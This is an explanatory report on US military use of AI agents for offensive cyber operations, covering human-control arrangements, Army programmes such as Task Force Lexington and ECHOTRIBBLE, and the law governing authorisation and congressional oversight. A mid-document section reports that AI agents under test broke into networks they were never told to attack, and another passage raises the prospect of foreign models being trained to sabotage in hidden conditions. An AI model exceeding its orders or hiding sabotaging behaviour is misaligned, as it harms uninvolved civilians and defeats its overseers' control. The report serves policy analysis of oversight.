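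Anthropic has not ruled out the US government using its models for offensive cyber operations. It allowed the Pentagon this use before the dispute, and neither of its two restrictions mentions hacking. In his February statement, Amodei said that military decisions belong to the department and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. The company has presented its wider release of Mythos, through Project Glasswing, as defensive.

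Small Wars Journal describes a tension between Anthropic's fear that others could turn Mythos into a weapon and its willingness to work inside a spy agency. These positions are compatible if the company worries mainly about criminals and hostile states. But a customer that trusts Glasswing to protect its software may still dislike the idea of Anthropic's engineers helping American spies find flaws.

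The restrictions could still affect some cyber work. An agent that shut down a hospital's power without human approval might kill people, and Anthropic could argue that this was lethal autonomous warfare. The surveillance restriction is probably more relevant to the NSA, because foreign communications often include Americans and an analyst might ask a model to sort all the messages. The court record doesn't cover how either restriction would apply in such cases.

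### What the other companies accepted

The companies that signed the classified-network agreements announced on 1 May 2026 allow the Pentagon "lawful operational use" of their technology, according to the Washington Examiner.

| Company | Publicly known terms | Access to classified work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Broad use, including offensive cyber operations, but no mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | First to get it; banned since March 2026, except for the NSA's experiments |
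| OpenAI | "Lawful operational use"; a reported "safety layer" | Since early 2026 |
| Google | "Lawful operational use" | Agreement reported in spring 2026 |
| SpaceX, Oracle, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services | "Lawful operational use" | Agreements announced in May 2026 |

The public phrase is the same for all of them, but individual contracts may contain other limits. OpenAI announced its deal hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called the safety layer reportedly agreed between OpenAI and the Pentagon "safety theater". Anthropic competes with OpenAI and had just lost the Pentagon as a customer, so his opinion is weak evidence about what the safety layer does.

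In day-to-day work, the two sets of terms may differ less than the dispute over them suggests. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its contractual restrictions and could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude, so it would have had to learn of a violation from a contractor or the press. But a company with a written restriction can then complain that the customer broke the contract. A company that agreed to any lawful use has to argue that the government broke the law, and it would rarely have the facts about a secret operation.

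A supplier on these terms also agrees in advance to uses that become lawful later, such as a new kind of surveillance if Congress allowed it. This is an advantage for the Pentagon, which doesn't want to renegotiate with every supplier each time the rules change.

### Ways to depend less on one company

Novotny's plan for swapping models would protect Cyber Command against the loss of a supplier. He told Axios he was "zero percent concerned about politics". Michael said in May that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". By August, Pentagon officials said close to 100% of the military systems that had used Claude Gov now ran other frontier models. They also said the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini four days after its commercial release. These officials had an interest in showing that the ban did no harm, and nobody has published a comparison of how well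 the replacements work.

Contractors found the change harder to follow. In mid-July the Air Force told many of them to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September, but within a month it told them to wait. Lockheed Martin expected only "minimal impacts" because no part of its work relies on a single model.

A command can easily replace a model when several are about equally good, but it loses capability if it switches from one that is clearly ahead. The NSA's continued use of Mythos suggests that its officials thought this loss would be too great. Claude Opus 5, the best model in Booz Allen's October ranking, also came from the banned company. Each new supplier also adds staff and systems that foreign spies could target. Switching would not help if every leading company refused the same use, though the 1 May agreements make this unlikely for now.

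An open-weight model reduces the supplier's influence further. Its maker publishes the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. The command doesn't need the maker's permission for each use, can keep the same version for as long as it likes, and can retrain the model to refuse fewer requests. Novotny has not ruled out Chinese open-weight models.

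A command that used a Chinese model instead of an American one would probably lose a moderate amount of capability, since the best Chinese model in Booz Allen's index was not far behind the best American one. The security risk is harder to estimate. A model on a closed network can't send secrets to its makers over the internet, but they could have trained it to behave badly in particular situations, for instance by writing attack code with a mistake that makes it easy to detect. Testers may miss behaviour that appears only under unusual conditions. An American open-weight model would reduce the risk of deliberate sabotage, but the command would still know little about the data used to train it.

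A command could also build its own model. Task Force Lexington, for example, avoids commercial frontier models. The builders would know what data went into the model and could train it on records of past operations, which no company has. But matching the commercial frontier takes far more computing power and specialist staff than a cyber command normally has, and the command already struggles to keep skilled people. A smaller model for one job, such as sorting logs from a particular kind of router, is more realistic. A model trained on secret operations would also need strong protection, because it might reveal some of them to anyone who can query it.

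## Human control of AI agents that attack

A command with a capable model and a contract that permits hacking must still decide how much an agent may do before a person steps in. Officials usually describe their decision with a phrase such as "human in the loop", which can refer to quite different arrangements.

### Three degrees of control

With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before the system takes it. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, a person sets the goal and the limits in advance, and the system then works without supervision. Officials don't always use the terms this way.

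| Degree of control | What it requires | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A connection to the agent, and time to read each request | The person approves without really checking |
| Human on the loop | A connection, a readable record, and a stop order that arrives in time | The person notices the problem too late |
| Human out of the loop | Limits that cover every situation the agent will meet | The agent meets a situation nobody planned for |

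How much human approval slows an agent depends on what counts as an action, because an agent may take hundreds of small steps during one intrusion. If a person needed 30 seconds to read each of 400 steps, the approvals alone would take more than three hours. In Booz Allen's factory test, one model needed just over 16 minutes to get from the outer boundary to the control zone. A headquarters that required approval of every step would lose most of the agent's speed.

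People will probably approve only some steps, and which steps they approve matters more than whether the system is called "human in the loop" or "human on the loop." Booz Allen's testers let the models cross the factory network alone but made them wait for a person's approval before moving any equipment. A cyber command could likewise let agents explore a network alone but require approval before they shut anything down. A human would then be on the loop during exploration and in the loop for the attack. This arrangement assumes that exploring does no harm, which is usually true, but some older industrial controllers stop working when they receive messages they weren't built to handle.

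A person's approval is also only as good as the information behind it. An operator who receives an agent's request to disable a server may know little about that server except what the agent has reported. According to *Losing the Loop*, published by the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, commanders may start to judge an operation by how coherent the model's account is instead of by what has happened, which creates "an illusion of precision and control". A second source of information, such as a record of network traffic, would let the operator check the agent's report, but a command may not have one inside a foreign network.

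People can set limits on an agent in advance in two ways. They can write the limits into its instructions, for instance by telling it to stay away from hospitals, and the model then has to interpret them. Or engineers can build them into the harness, so that the software refuses to contact any machine outside an approved list, whatever the model proposes. Harness limits are more dependable, but they only cover what someone has thought of and can express as a rule. Engineers can easily restrict an agent to a list of 40 machines, for example, but would find it much harder to write a rule against endangering patients.

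### Task Force Lexington

Army Cyber Command has probably explained how it controls its agents more fully in public than any other American cyber headquarters. Eubank set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 and revealed it in August at a conference in Augusta, Georgia. According to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026), it had about eight to ten civilians and service members under a lieutenant colonel. Members of the command had visited AI experts on the West Coast and concluded that a small group with no other job would work best.

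The group builds agents and their harnesses, trains the agents, and takes requests from the rest of the command. The requests range from help with routine situation reports to agents that play the attacker in exercises. The group took about 45 days to produce agents that could follow human workflows. Eubank cited token prices and a lack of AI governance as reasons for avoiding commercial frontier models. Less capable agents are probably less useful against a difficult target, but they are also less likely to find a way around a restriction.

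Each agent has a work role from the human cyber force, such as host analyst, and a job qualification record that lists the skills the role requires. According to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026), the agent then goes on a mission "with a human watching". When it makes a mistake, its trainers show it the correct way and it retrains.

This gives commanders a familiar standard and should catch ordinary errors. But examiners can assume that a person they qualify has common sense. William Marcellino, who studies military AI at RAND, told The Intercept that the military trusts a 19-year-old Marine corporal with a loaded weapon partly because the corporal knows enough about the world to recognise a bad idea. *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that he said current public AI technology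 lacks this. Copies of an agent also share its weaknesses. If one human analyst misreads a log, a colleague may read it correctly, but ten copies of the same agent would probably all misread it.

By August the command had 17 "agentic mission elements" at work, plus a team of agents that plays the attacker. The elements search the military's own networks for intruders every day. DefenseScoop's count of 17 seems to include elements of Cyber Protection Teams, which AFCEA lists separately, and neither account gives how many agents are in an element.

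In October Eubank described a larger effort. The task force had mapped out a Cyber Protection Team made up entirely of agents and had started sharing its tools with the Department of War Cyber Defense Command, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026). "Mapped out" suggests a plan for each role, perhaps with some agents already trained, rather than a complete team on duty. The agents work first in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and then on the Army's part of the military network. Eubank said none had "strayed" so far, and that the command wants to reduce the guardrails gradually as the agents learn.

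*US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board inside the command decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised. This may be the AI Governance Board that the command's public affairs chief described a year earlier in *Forging the Future* (Roman, 2025). She wrote that the board had begun by overseeing a tool that reviews documents, and she described a plan to reach "semi-autonomous digital agents by 2033". Little more than a year later, the command was already considering which agents could work alone, so the schedule seems to have moved up considerably.

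Eubank has used several terms in his assurances about human control. In August he said that "humans are all responsible for risk" and that humans were "in and on the loop" as the command operates, defends and attacks. In October he said that all work was "safeguarded with a human in the loop", according to MeriTalk (2026).

The statement about responsibility gives little information about control, because an officer can be responsible for an agent that he has no practical way to stop. Only people can be court-martialed, so a person will be responsible under any of the three arrangements.

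The claim that a human is in the loop is hard to reconcile with the pace of the work. Ceder said each team of agents checks in with its human team daily, and Eubank said an agent could finish in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, an agent does about three months of human work in a day, more than anyone can check in an afternoon. The human team must be checking only a sample or the conclusions, which is closer to having a human on the loop than in it. This is probably acceptable for sorting logs, because a mistake does little harm and someone can correct it later.

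It is also unclear how far Lexington's record applies to attacks. Eubank lists attacking among the missions in which the command uses AI, but his concrete examples concern the military's own networks, where the owner consents and can repair any damage. Even on those networks, he said in October, the hard part would be whether "we as humans" were ready to let an agent act, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*.

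### ECHOTRIBBLE

Four days before Eubank spoke in October, Army Cyber Command's technology centre and a defence nonprofit had picked a company's proposal for agents with much less supervision. The proposal was for ECHOTRIBBLE, a programme to build agents that find and disable targets in computer networks. The nonprofit, the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC) in Augusta, connects the Army with companies. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), published in The Intercept on 19 October, brought the programme to wide attention using documents that the Army had circulated to potential contractors.

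In *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, Stanciuc (2026) had not seen the leaked documents but found web pages and slides that CFIC had published. The agents would navigate a network on their own while "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". On one of the web pages, CFIC wrote that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight".

In a leaked question-and-answer document for vendors, the Army described ECHOTRIBBLE as "primarily focused" on offensive missions, according to the summary of The Intercept's report in Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026). The document describes neutralising as "disabling the threat completely or temporarily, deleting the threat from the target". Deleting a threat from a target sounds more like cleaning an infected computer than attacking one. The phrase might refer to removing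 an enemy's hacking tools from someone else's machine, which could count as defence under American doctrine. Without the leaked document, it would be hard to tell whether the programme was mainly for attack or defence.

The Army has stated few limits on these agents. Operators can set "predefined triggers" that determine what the agents attack and where. Army Cyber Command and its technology centre decide the rules of engagement, which govern when a force may attack, according to Tom's Hardware. Neither has published them. Army Cyber Command did not answer The Intercept's questions about how it would prevent unintended damage, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026).

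The Army has published much more demanding requirements for its defensive agents. Project Griffin must keep a "complete and automated audit trail" of its actions, DefenseScoop reported, in addition to the kill switch and undo function. Similar requirements for ECHOTRIBBLE may exist in documents that have not leaked. But according to The Intercept's documents, the offensive agents should report back to the Army as little as possible. Operators would then have little to watch and might have no way to send a stop order.

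The programme is at an early stage. Companies submitted 65 white papers, five of them presented their ideas in early October, and an assessment team picked one on 8 October. CFIC did not name the winner, and the contract was still to come. Slides from a June event for vendors listed a prototype for about 23 November, roughly six months after the start of work. If the main work begins only with the contract, the six months would end in April 2027 at the earliest. Nobody has publicly reported a working tool.

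### Cyber Command's assurance

Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, seemed to rule out such an agent months before the leak. He told Axios that the command "would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool" and then find that it had turned something on by accident. He also said that existing military rules cover the danger to civilian systems.

His assurance and the requirement for "minimal human oversight" don't conflict yet, because he was talking about using tools and ECHOTRIBBLE is still a plan for a prototype. The Army could build an agent that can work alone and still order its teams to supervise it closely. But the design limits that supervision, because a person can approve an action only if the agent sends a request, and can stop the agent only if an order reaches it. Neither is possible if the agent has no connection or stays silent to avoid detection.

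Novotny's assurance on behalf of Cyber Command should also cover ECHOTRIBBLE, an Army tool, once a joint team uses it on a mission, because Cyber Command owns the offensive capabilities that the services' operators use.

The two positions could be consistent if an officer who chooses the target, sets the triggers and orders the launch counts as being in the loop. An out-of-the-loop tool would then be one that starts without anybody's decision, which fits Novotny's remark about turning something on by accident. But by that standard, many guided missiles that nobody can call back after launch would also have a human in the loop. By the usual definitions, a person who only sets the goal and the triggers is out of the loop from then on.

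Both statements can therefore be true only if the assurance is much weaker than most people would assume. Cyber Command may also not have decided how much human oversight to require, since Axios reported that it was testing different levels. The ECHOTRIBBLE contract could settle part of this question by requiring the agents to wait for approval before they disable anything.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

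In 2026, AI agents under test attacked systems that nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing, according to AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Agents also broke into Australian government computers. In November, US senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked the White House for strong security standards for autonomous agents, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026).

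David Krueger, a machine learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told The Intercept that giving autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats was "incredibly dangerous". He based his warning on attacks against unintended targets, and the companies' own disclosures support him on that point.

Agents should be easier to control in a developer's test than in a foreign network. The developer owns the machines, can record what the agents do and can switch them off, yet some agents still got out. In a foreign network, a command can rely only on the limits it built into the agent beforehand and whatever connection it keeps. But the incidents involved models from two of the leading companies, while Lexington's agents are probably less capable and do narrow jobs under daily supervision. The incidents are therefore a stronger warning for ECHOTRIBBLE than for Lexington,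 especially if the company that builds ECHOTRIBBLE uses a frontier model.

Even a low failure rate matters if a command uses agents routinely. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of attacking something outside its orders on each run. The chance that this happens at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 95% for 300 runs. If each of Lexington's 17 elements did one run a day, the command would reach 300 runs in 18 days.

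| Chance of failure per run | At least one failure in 30 runs | In 300 runs | In 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 95% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

These rates are assumptions, since neither the Army nor Cyber Command has published real ones, but they illustrate how much a supervisor can help. If someone watching the agent stopped nine out of ten failures before they did harm, the harmful rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of at least one accident in 300 runs would fall from 95% to 26%. A programme that keeps contact with the agent to a minimum gives up most of this benefit.

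By the same arithmetic, an agent with a 1% failure rate would get through 300 runs without a failure about one time in twenty. A command that saw 300 clean runs could be fairly confident that the rate was below 1%, but not that it was much lower. To be equally confident that the rate was below 0.01%, it would need about 30,000 clean runs. Eubank's report that no agent has strayed is hard to interpret because he didn't say how many runs the agents had made or how carefully anyone had checked them.

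The calculation also assumes that runs are independent. Failures probably come in clusters, because copies of an agent share the same flaws. A thousand runs may go well until the agents meet an unfamiliar kind of network, where many fail at once. Tests in a sandbox modelled on the Army's own network would not reveal this problem.

### A route through a water utility

Hyrum Anderson, who heads the AI security company Abundant, worried about the route ECHOTRIBBLE's agents would take. According to Tom's Hardware, he asked whether an agent might go through an American water utility because the adversary was running its operation from there, and "take that down too".

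The law of war governs attacks by AI agents in an armed conflict. The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at military objectives, never at civilians or civilian property. The rule of proportionality forbids a commander to launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The United States has not ratified the 1977 treaty that sets out both rules in detail, but it accepts them as binding custom.

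Suppose a foreign military runs its hacking from a server inside a water company that supplies 50,000 people and a hospital, and an American AI agent has orders to disable the server. The company is civilian, but the enemy's use of the server can make the server a military objective, and so a lawful target. The pumps remain civilian, so an agent that shuts off their controls because they are in its way has attacked civilian property.

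Passing through a company's network without damaging anything may not count as an attack. Lawyers generally reserve the term for operations that cause injury or damage, and they disagree about whether a system that temporarily stops working has been damaged.

To obey the rule of distinction, the agent has to tell the server from the pumps inside a network where machines are seldom labeled with their owner and purpose. Human operators have the same difficulty, but they can stop and ask an intelligence analyst.

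To judge proportionality, someone has to estimate how many people would lose water, for how long, and whether the hospital has its own reserve. If disabling the server might stop the pumps for an hour at night but would end a serious attack on American forces, the operation is probably lawful. If the outage might last a week and the enemy could move to another server the same day, it probably isn't. The law has no formula for comparing military advantage with civilian harm, so the comparison depends on how a reasonable commander would judge it with the information available at the time.

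An agent that chooses its own route makes this judgement much harder. The officer who orders the launch doesn't know that the agent will enter the water company, so he can weigh the harm only for the networks he expects it to cross. He could restrict the agent to networks that his staff have assessed, or he could leave the weighing to the agent. A legal review before the tool enters service can examine how the agent works in general, but it can't assess a route the agent hasn't chosen yet.

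Attackers must also call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. With a human on the loop, the supervisor has to notice the problem and stop the attack. An ECHOTRIBBLE agent that had no contact with its operators would have to do this itself.

Novotny believes existing rules and testing are enough. If his command trained a model to hack an entire country, he told Axios, "we know going in about hospitals, schools and so on", and the command would check that the model did as it was told. Planners can put a hospital's known addresses on a list of forbidden networks, but they can't list a company if they don't know the enemy is using its computers. Anderson pointed out that many small businesses, law firms and operators of critical infrastructure have no security specialist on staff. An agent might therefore break into them easily, and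 they might recover slowly from any damage.

If an agent damaged the pumps against its instructions, the officer who launched it would not have deliberately attacked civilian property. Investigators would have to decide whether he should have expected the damage. After the incidents of 2026, he would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. If the utility was American, as in Anderson's example, the military would also need legal authority to act on a domestic company's network.

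### Disconnected networks and machine-speed opponents

Supporters of more autonomy reply that an agent sometimes can't ask for approval. Some valuable targets are on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, so an agent inside one can't contact its operators. An opponent that uses AI for defence might also find and expel the agent while a person was still reading its request. Pugh, the Army's cyber adviser, adds that bad actors may use AI to do harm whatever rules the United States adopts, according to MeriTalk.

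The US military has long accepted this reasoning for some weapons. Phalanx, a gun system that protects ships from incoming missiles, and the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems can all fire under defined conditions without a person pulling the trigger for each shot, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). A ship's crew may have only seconds to react to a missile. But these systems follow fixed rules, so engineers can in principle specify everything they will do, which nobody can do for an agent built on a large AI model. Phalanx also fires at fast objects heading for a ship, and few civilian objects fit that description, whereas civilian and military machines in a computer network may look the same.

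Most of the public evidence for the argument from speed concerns defence. In April 2026 the Army held a wargame with executives from 14 technology companies about an imaginary crisis in the Indo-Pacific. They looked at how agents could help fend off continuous cyberattacks, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). Afterwards the Army considered a "risk continuum" policy that might give its defensive agents more autonomy in wartime, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. Pugh has described Project Griffin as a response to the possibility of thousands of autonomous attacks at once.

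The argument from speed is convincing for defence, because a mistaken block is easy to undo, whereas a slow response may let an intruder spread through the network. Some caution still makes sense, because an agent that acts on a monitoring tool's alerts needs a low rate of false alarms. According to The Vanguard USA, Pugh said that the Army's monitoring tool, Panoptic Junction, detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90%, but that figure doesn't cover false alarms.

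Attackers usually choose when to act, so they have less need for speed than defenders. A team that has prepared for months to switch off a radar can get approval for the attack days in advance. Speed matters most while the agent is moving between machines and a defender may notice it. A command could approve those moves in advance for a particular set of networks and still have a person approve the final step. The agent might be discovered while it waits for approval, but a command that holds hidden access for years already accepts that risk.

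Speed matters more when the other side has started the attack and an American team wants to stop it at its source. Even then, blocking the attack on the home network first often gives a person time to decide whether to act abroad.

The case for autonomy is strongest for isolated targets, because extra staff and planning can't give operators a connection to the agent. But the agent often has to reach the isolated network through connected networks that may belong to civilians. The Army could require close supervision until the agent arrives, and then rely on a named target, a short list of permitted actions and a time limit. These limits would have to be strict, since hospitals and power plants also isolate some of their equipment.

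This argument covers only part of the stated requirement for ECHOTRIBBLE. According to Stanciuc, CFIC wants the tool to work in "contested, air-gapped, or cloud-native systems", and the demand for minimal oversight applies to all of them, but cloud systems normally have a connection. On a connected network, the more likely reason to limit communication is secrecy, since every message between the agent and its operators could reveal it. A commander could accept a higher risk of discovery to keep the ability to stop the agent, and that would usually be the better choice near civilian systems.

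## Who authorises and oversees AI in offensive cyber operations

Army Cyber Command can decide how closely to supervise its AI agents, but it needs permission from the President or the Secretary of Defense to attack a foreign network. Congress has a right to be told about the operation. The main rules are in Title 10, the part of the U.S. Code that governs the armed forces. Congress wrote most of them between 2012 and 2021, before any AI agent could carry out a whole intrusion.

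Suppose a foreign military is using servers it rents abroad to break into the computers of American ports, and the United States is at peace with that country. Cyber Command proposes to disable the servers, using an AI agent for much of the work inside the foreign network.

### Permission to act

The planners first write a concept of operations. In it, they describe what the team will do and assess the political risks, such as how likely the other country is to retaliate. They also estimate the harm to bystanders and the chance that someone detects the operation.

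The legal basis is section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. Under it, the Secretary of Defense prepares the armed forces for cyber operations and conducts them "when appropriately authorized", to defend the United States and its allies. The original 2015 version covered only operations in response to malicious activity by a foreign power. In 2018 Congress added clandestine operations and affirmed that the military may act short of hostilities, for instance to deter an enemy or to prepare a network for later use. The team can therefore act against the servers without a war, and could have gained access to them long before the break-ins at the ports.

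Congress did not define "appropriately authorized". Presidential orders determine how much of the decision the President hands to the Secretary. The best known is National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, or NSPM-13, which President Trump signed in 2018 to replace an Obama directive that had put most significant operations through a long review by several departments. It allowed the President to delegate defined kinds of operation to the Secretary, who could then approve them faster. The text is classified. The Biden administration reviewed it in 2022 and reportedly kept most of the delegation while giving other departments somewhat more say. Nextgov/FCW reported in 2025 that the second Trump administration planned to revisit the main cyber policies. The text of any replacement for NSPM-13 issued since then is not public.

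Congress has also granted narrower permissions. Since 2022 the President may authorise Cyber Command to act in foreign networks if a foreign power is running an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of cyberattacks against the government or critical infrastructure. The port break-ins would probably qualify. A 2023 provision allows operations against Mexican criminal organisations that smuggle drugs, people or weapons across the southern border.

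The Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy is outside this chain of command. Sutton (2026), in *On CYBERCOM Posture*, told the House committee that she supervises policy and has authority over the cyber forces' readiness, organisation and specialised equipment, but not over operational matters. Her office can therefore influence which AI tools the forces get but does not decide when to use them.

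These steps are the same when an AI agent does the hacking. A careful Secretary would ask how the agent behaves in unexpected situations, but section 394 doesn't require this.

### How covert action differs

A covert action is an operation meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role. The President must sign a written finding that the action is necessary, and normally has to inform the congressional intelligence committees before it begins. "Traditional military activities" are exempt from these requirements.

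The operation against the servers also looks covert, since Cyber Command would rather the foreign military didn't know who disabled them. Until 2018 it was unclear whether such operations needed a presidential finding. Congress then settled in section 394 that clandestine military operations in cyberspace count as traditional military activities, which don't need one.

The exemption applies only if the President or the Secretary has authorised the operation. The operation must also be part of an approved plan in anticipation of hostilities, protect the United States or its military systems against attacks, or support "information related capabilities". The operation against the servers fits the second of these purposes. The third is vague enough to cover many activities, including some propaganda work.

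If Cyber Command uses an AI agent to disable servers, the defence committees are told afterwards. For the CIA to do the same, the President would need to sign a finding, and the intelligence committees would normally be told before the operation. Section 394 therefore lets the military act faster, but Congress loses the chance to object in advance.

### Legal review of the weapon

Before a military department (the Army, Navy or Air Force) approves a cyber tool as a weapon, its lawyers review whether the tool is legal under international law. Section 396 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Defense to send the congressional defence committees the aggregated results of these reviews every quarter, and to notify them in writing within 48 hours after the military uses an approved tool as a weapon.

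These rules work best for a tool that stays the same after the review. If Cyber Command swaps models as Novotny plans, the lawyers might approve an agent in March that, by June, runs on a different model and behaves differently under the same name. Section 396 does not specify how large a change must be to require another review.

It is also unclear when an agent becomes a weapon. An agent that only maps the foreign network probably isn't one, so nobody would have to report its use under section 396 until someone gave it a way to disable the servers. Because the quarterly results are aggregated, the committees could learn that lawyers had approved a dozen tools without learning that some of them choose their own route through a network.

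### What Congress hears and when

Section 395 requires written notice to the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both houses within 48 hours of a "sensitive military cyber operation". An offensive or defensive operation counts as sensitive if the armed forces carry it out, it is meant to have an effect on a foreign country or terrorist organisation, and the United States is not in publicly acknowledged hostilities with the target. It must also carry a medium or high risk of harm to bystanders, a gain or loss of intelligence, political retaliation, or unwanted detection. The Secretary can add other operations.

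Cyber Command would have to report the operation against the servers if its planners rated any of these risks medium or high, and they probably would, since a foreign military might well retaliate. But the duty to notify depends heavily on the Pentagon's own estimates, which are harder to make for an agent that finds its own way through a network. If the planners wrongly rated every risk low, Congress might not hear about the operation within 48 hours. An operation that results in medium or high collateral effects must also be reported, whatever the planners expected.

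The exception for acknowledged hostilities is important because American forces fought Iran in 2026. If the government has acknowledged those hostilities, section 395 doesn't cover a cyberattack on an Iranian network, however risky the attack is. Section 396 would still require notice to the committees within 48 hours if the attack used an approved cyber weapon.

The deadline also runs from the end of the operation, and Congress did not define when an operation ends. The end is easy to identify if a team disables a server in one night. An AI agent that stays in a network for a year and acts when certain conditions arise could finish its first attack long before anyone considers the operation over.

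The slower channel is a quarterly briefing under U.S. Code section 484. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the head of Cyber Command and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, or people they send, must brief the committees on all offensive and significant defensive operations of the previous three months, including clandestine ones, but they do not have to say which operations used AI. They must also report on the readiness of the Cyber Mission Force and on any new presidential directives or delegations. If the White House replaces NSPM-13, the committees should find out within about three months, even if the change is never made public.

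The three sections on notices and briefings read the same in copies that the legal database PolicyRisk updated in April 2026, including its *Notification Requirements for Sensitive Military Cyber Operations*. Those copies leave out the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), which covers only selected provisions, mentions no change to the three sections. It lists a ban on using funds to change the authorities of Cyber Command's commander.

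### Where the rules mention AI

The provisions on authorising and reporting operations barely mention AI. A 2023 note attached to section 394 encourages the Pentagon to use more of it. The department's chief AI officer must gather data on foreign networks from across the military, apply "advanced analytics, including artificial intelligence" to it to support the planning of cyber operations, and brief Congress on this work twice a year. The note does not authorise any data collection that other laws forbid, but it sets no conditions on what an AI system may do during an operation.

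The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. However, the January 2023 edition excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, as the first edition did in 2012. Unless the Pentagon has since dropped the exclusion, the Army can build ECHOTRIBBLE's agents without this senior review, no matter how little supervision they get, while an equally independent drone could need it twice. The exclusion would be reasonable if the Pentagon had a separate policy for cyber agents, and it may have a classified one.

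The Biden White House came much closer to regulating such agents in October 2024, when it issued a framework for AI in national security agencies. The framework's "high-impact" uses included malicious software that lets AI write or rewrite code without human guidance, if the software could behave unexpectedly, spread by itself or damage critical infrastructure. Agencies had to assess the risks and test the system before such a use. In January 2025 Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the framework and told officials to review everything done under that order. It is unclear whether the framework still binds the Pentagon. A Pentagon memo of January 2026 calls for an "'AI-first' warfighting force". Sutton told the House committee that the department would integrate frontier AI "urgently, yet with the appropriate safeguards", but did not list the safeguards.

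The fiscal 2026 defence act contains more rules on AI than the cyber statutes do, mostly about buying and testing it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must write a security policy for all its AI systems, covering poisoned data and unauthorised access. It must also set up a team to assess AI models, with standards for performance, testing and compliance with the department's ethical principles. Both provisions would presumably cover an AI agent used for cyber attacks, since neither is limited to particular missions.

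The same act bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, or AI systems from China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. The Secretary can grant waivers case by case for research, evaluation, or activities supporting functions such as counterintelligence. Novotny's idea of letting operators choose an open-source Chinese model would probably need a waiver, which makes it less convenient than he suggested.

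The House passed its version of the fiscal 2027 defence act on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The bill would create a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. The programme would cover development and testing as well as use, so an agent that exceeded its limits in an Army sandbox might become a reportable incident before it was deployed. The House Armed Services Committee put the programme first among the cyber provisions, as section 1501.

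The Senate committee's bill focuses more on spreading AI agents than on recording their mistakes. It would set up a department-wide "ecosystem" for deploying them, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. It would also create an under secretary for cyber, information and networks, who would serve as both the department's chief information officer and the Secretary's principal cyber adviser, a role that Sutton now holds. The same official would be responsible for the security of the military's own networks and would advise on offensive cyber operations.

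Neither bill had become law by late autumn. A Senate vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July because Democrats objected to the military action against Iran and the size of the budget. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still referred to the act by its bill number. Negotiations between the two houses could still remove the incident programme.

### Bodies that only build tools

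An operation triggers several of these duties, so a critic can argue that an organisation which only builds hacking tools for others to use will escape most oversight. By the time Congress is notified, the important choices about a tool, such as whether an agent must wait for approval before it disables anything, may be a year or two old. The argument is somewhat persuasive for agents like ECHOTRIBBLE's, whose planned design would limit how closely anyone could supervise them later.

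| Rule | What sets it off | Does it reach a tool nobody has used yet? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 395, notice within 48 hours | A sensitive operation | No |
| Section 396, notice within 48 hours | Use of an approved cyber weapon | No |
| Section 396, quarterly results | Legal reviews by the Army, Navy or Air Force | Yes, once one of them reviews it |
| Section 484, quarterly briefing | Offensive and significant defensive operations | Only if the briefers choose to mention it |
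| Section 485, quarterly briefing | Counterterrorism, irregular warfare and "other sensitive activities" | Possibly |
| Yearly budget | A request for money | Yes, if the documents identify it |

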